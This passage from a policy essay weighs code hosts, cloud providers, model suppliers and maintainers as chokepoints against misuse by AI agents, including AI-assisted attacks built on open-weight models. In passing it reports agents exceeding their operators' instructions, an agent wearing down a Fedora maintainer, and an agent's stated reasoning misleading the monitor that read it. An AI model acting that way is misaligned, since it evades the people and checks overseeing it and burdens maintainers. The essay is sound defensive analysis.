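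Platforms can also act on the whole attack. A maintainer can reject one malicious pull request, while a code host can search every public repository for the same file and revoke every token involved. GitHub disabled Microsoft's compromised repositories in under two minutes. If GitHub can respond that fast, it may not matter that an attacker can open another account next week.

Even a temporary effect can be useful, because ten weeks without an attack would give a project time to repair a vulnerable workflow, and the same method would then fail. A four-month pause in spam, by contrast, left people's inboxes as exposed as before.

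### The case against

Everything before that last step can happen somewhere else. The operator can copy a public repository, look for flaws and write an exploit on a private machine, using an open-weight model that no company can switch off. If GitHub removes the exploit, the operator can publish it on another host, as when Nightmare-Eclipse's tools turned up on GitLab. If one cloud provider closes the operator's account, the operator can get a machine from another provider through a reseller.

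Open-weight models are good enough to make this a real option. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi performed competitively with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Newer versions of Kimi have followed, so an attacker who loses access to a commercial model need not fall far behind.

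On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attackers working this way in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining agent frameworks designed for authorised security tests with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC said the most prominent framework was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

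The rise was recent. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed an increase in attacks to match the record number of software patches. The NCSC's phrase is also a description rather than a measurement, and it covers attacks on organisations in general, so it doesn't show how many went through a code host or a rented machine.

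The same statement gives defenders some reason for optimism. The frameworks are noisy on a network, so they are easy to detect for now, and Martin quotes the NCSC as saying that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The weaknesses weren't new, but a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. GitHub can help by finding leaked keys first, though it can do nothing about the attacker's model.

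The arguments for and against using developer platforms as chokepoints are mostly about different parts of an attack. A platform can't easily stop someone from preparing an attack, but it is well placed to stop that person from changing a project it hosts. It loses much of that advantage if the attacker has a stolen token, because it then has to distinguish the thief from the token's owner.

### What platforms earn from agents

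GitHub sells its own agent and charges for many of the models and CI minutes that agents use. The large cloud companies rent machines to agents' operators and also sell access to AI models. A strict limit on agents would cost these companies sales and might send customers to a competitor. It would also undermine their argument that agents are ready to do more of a developer's work.

How much this conflict matters depends on who the misuse harms. A provider loses money when someone takes free compute, so it has good reason to intervene, and CI services did act against miners even when this hurt honest users. A cloud provider can also lose money when keys are stolen, because the victim may refuse to pay the bill. But when a paying customer's agent sends poor pull requests to a hundred projects, the maintainers do the extra work while the platform collects the fees.

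GitHub has reasons to protect maintainers. Their projects attract other users, and many maintainers could move to another host if reviewing on GitHub became unbearable. GitHub has given them tools for refusing pull requests, including those from its own agent. There is no public evidence that it spares paying customers who break its rules. But the tools are optional and leave the work with maintainers. A limit on how many projects one account can approach would shift more of the burden to operators and might reduce GitHub's sales.

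How a cloud provider handles a complaint also depends on how much the customer spends, and has little to do with how dangerous the agent is. An hour of staff time spent on a complaint can cost more than the provider earns in a month from a $10 machine, so the cheapest responses are to ignore the complaint or close the account without much investigation. A customer who spends millions will probably get a phone call.

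One possible remedy, based on Visa's fines, is to fine intermediaries that ignore violations. That could backfire if a platform responded by banning every suspicious account, because current detectors are often wrong. A safer rule would penalise a platform for ignoring specific, well-supported reports. GitHub could also publish how it enforces its rules against its own agent and other companies' agents, so that outsiders could check for favouritism.

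### Model suppliers and maintainers

The company that serves the model can intervene earliest. It can see the prompt and the agent's stated reasoning, so it has the best chance of telling an authorised security test from a real attack. Anthropic and OpenAI say they now have safeguards that would have caught the PyPI and Hugging Face incidents. The company serving the model can also stop an agent across every platform at once, which neither GitHub nor a cloud provider can do.

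But the supplier has no control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When attackers use the illegal resellers that the NCSC mentions, the supplier may know only the reseller's account. Suppliers also earn money from each request. An agent's reasoning can mislead the monitor that reads it, as happened at Anthropic. Suppliers are probably the best chokepoint for people who want the strongest commercial models, but a weak one for people who can manage without them.

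Maintainers intervene last and don't need to know anything about the operator. They can refuse a change because it is dangerous, badly written or unwanted. Switching models or opening a new account doesn't get around that refusal, so the maintainer is the hardest party to avoid when an agent has no write access.

But maintainers have little time and see only their own projects. Fedora's case showed that an agent can wear a maintainer down, and myNetwork's maintainer had help from a student who happened to look at the code. An attacker with a stolen token that has write access may never need a maintainer's approval. Platforms can help by requiring a second person to approve important changes, so that one stolen account isn't enough.

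### Who tells whom about abuse

Each platform has only part of the information, so sharing could fill some of these gaps. In the best-established exchange, GitHub reports leaked keys to the providers that issued them. This works because the evidence is a short string, the provider can check whether it is genuine, and nobody has to judge the customer's intentions.

Exchanges about agents' behaviour seem more improvised. AISI and Wiz each contacted GitHub about misuse they had found. After the Hugging Face break-in, a channel for sending the attacker's addresses to the major AI companies might have helped OpenAI identify its agents sooner, but only if OpenAI had matched the addresses to its own traffic.

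The companies disclose little about whether they routinely share information on banned customers or suspicious patterns. The proposed Cloud Security Act might not help much, since a cloud provider's report to the US government wouldn't necessarily reach the code host that the agent attacked.

Experience with spam shows why sharing helps but isn't enough. One of Levchenko and colleagues' feeds contained 35,506 domains and another 2.1 million, so an investigator with a single feed could have seen only a small part of the trade. But even shared blocklists missed most of what MaxiDed's customers put online. In 2017 its servers had 15,494 host names, and the most complete list researchers checked contained 644 of them, about 4%. Some of the unlisted names were legitimate, but two-thirds of MaxiDed's customers had bought servers that allowed abuse.

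Sharing also spreads mistakes. If GitHub wrongly flags a developer and five other services copy the decision, the developer loses access to all six and may have to appeal to each. Platforms can reduce that risk by sharing evidence the recipient can check, such as a malicious file, a stolen token or the address an attack came from at a given time. A bare statement that an account "looks like a harmful agent" would be much less useful, and under European privacy law a company would need a good reason to pass on personal details with it.

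The conditions apply very differently to the four kinds of misuse:

| Misuse | Concentration | Visibility | Costly replacement | Incentive | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contributions | High, because the project is on one host | Good for volume, poor for quality | Low with free accounts | Mixed, because maintainers bear most of the cost | Clear for bulk activity, weak for one poor pull request |
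| Taking compute | Low, with many CI services and hosts | Good for mining, poor for agents' jobs | Low for free accounts, higher with a card check | Strong, because the provider pays | Strong |
| Deliberate attack | High where the target is, low for the attacker's machines | Good for known malware, poor for disguised code or stolen tokens | Low for new accounts, higher for trusted ones | Usually strong, especially once the attack is public | Strong on the platform, none over a private machine |
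| Exceeding instructions | High where the agent causes harm | The action is visible, but the operator's intention isn't | Matters less if the operator wants the agent to stop | Mixed, because the operator may be a good customer | Strong enough to stop access, even without proof of intent |
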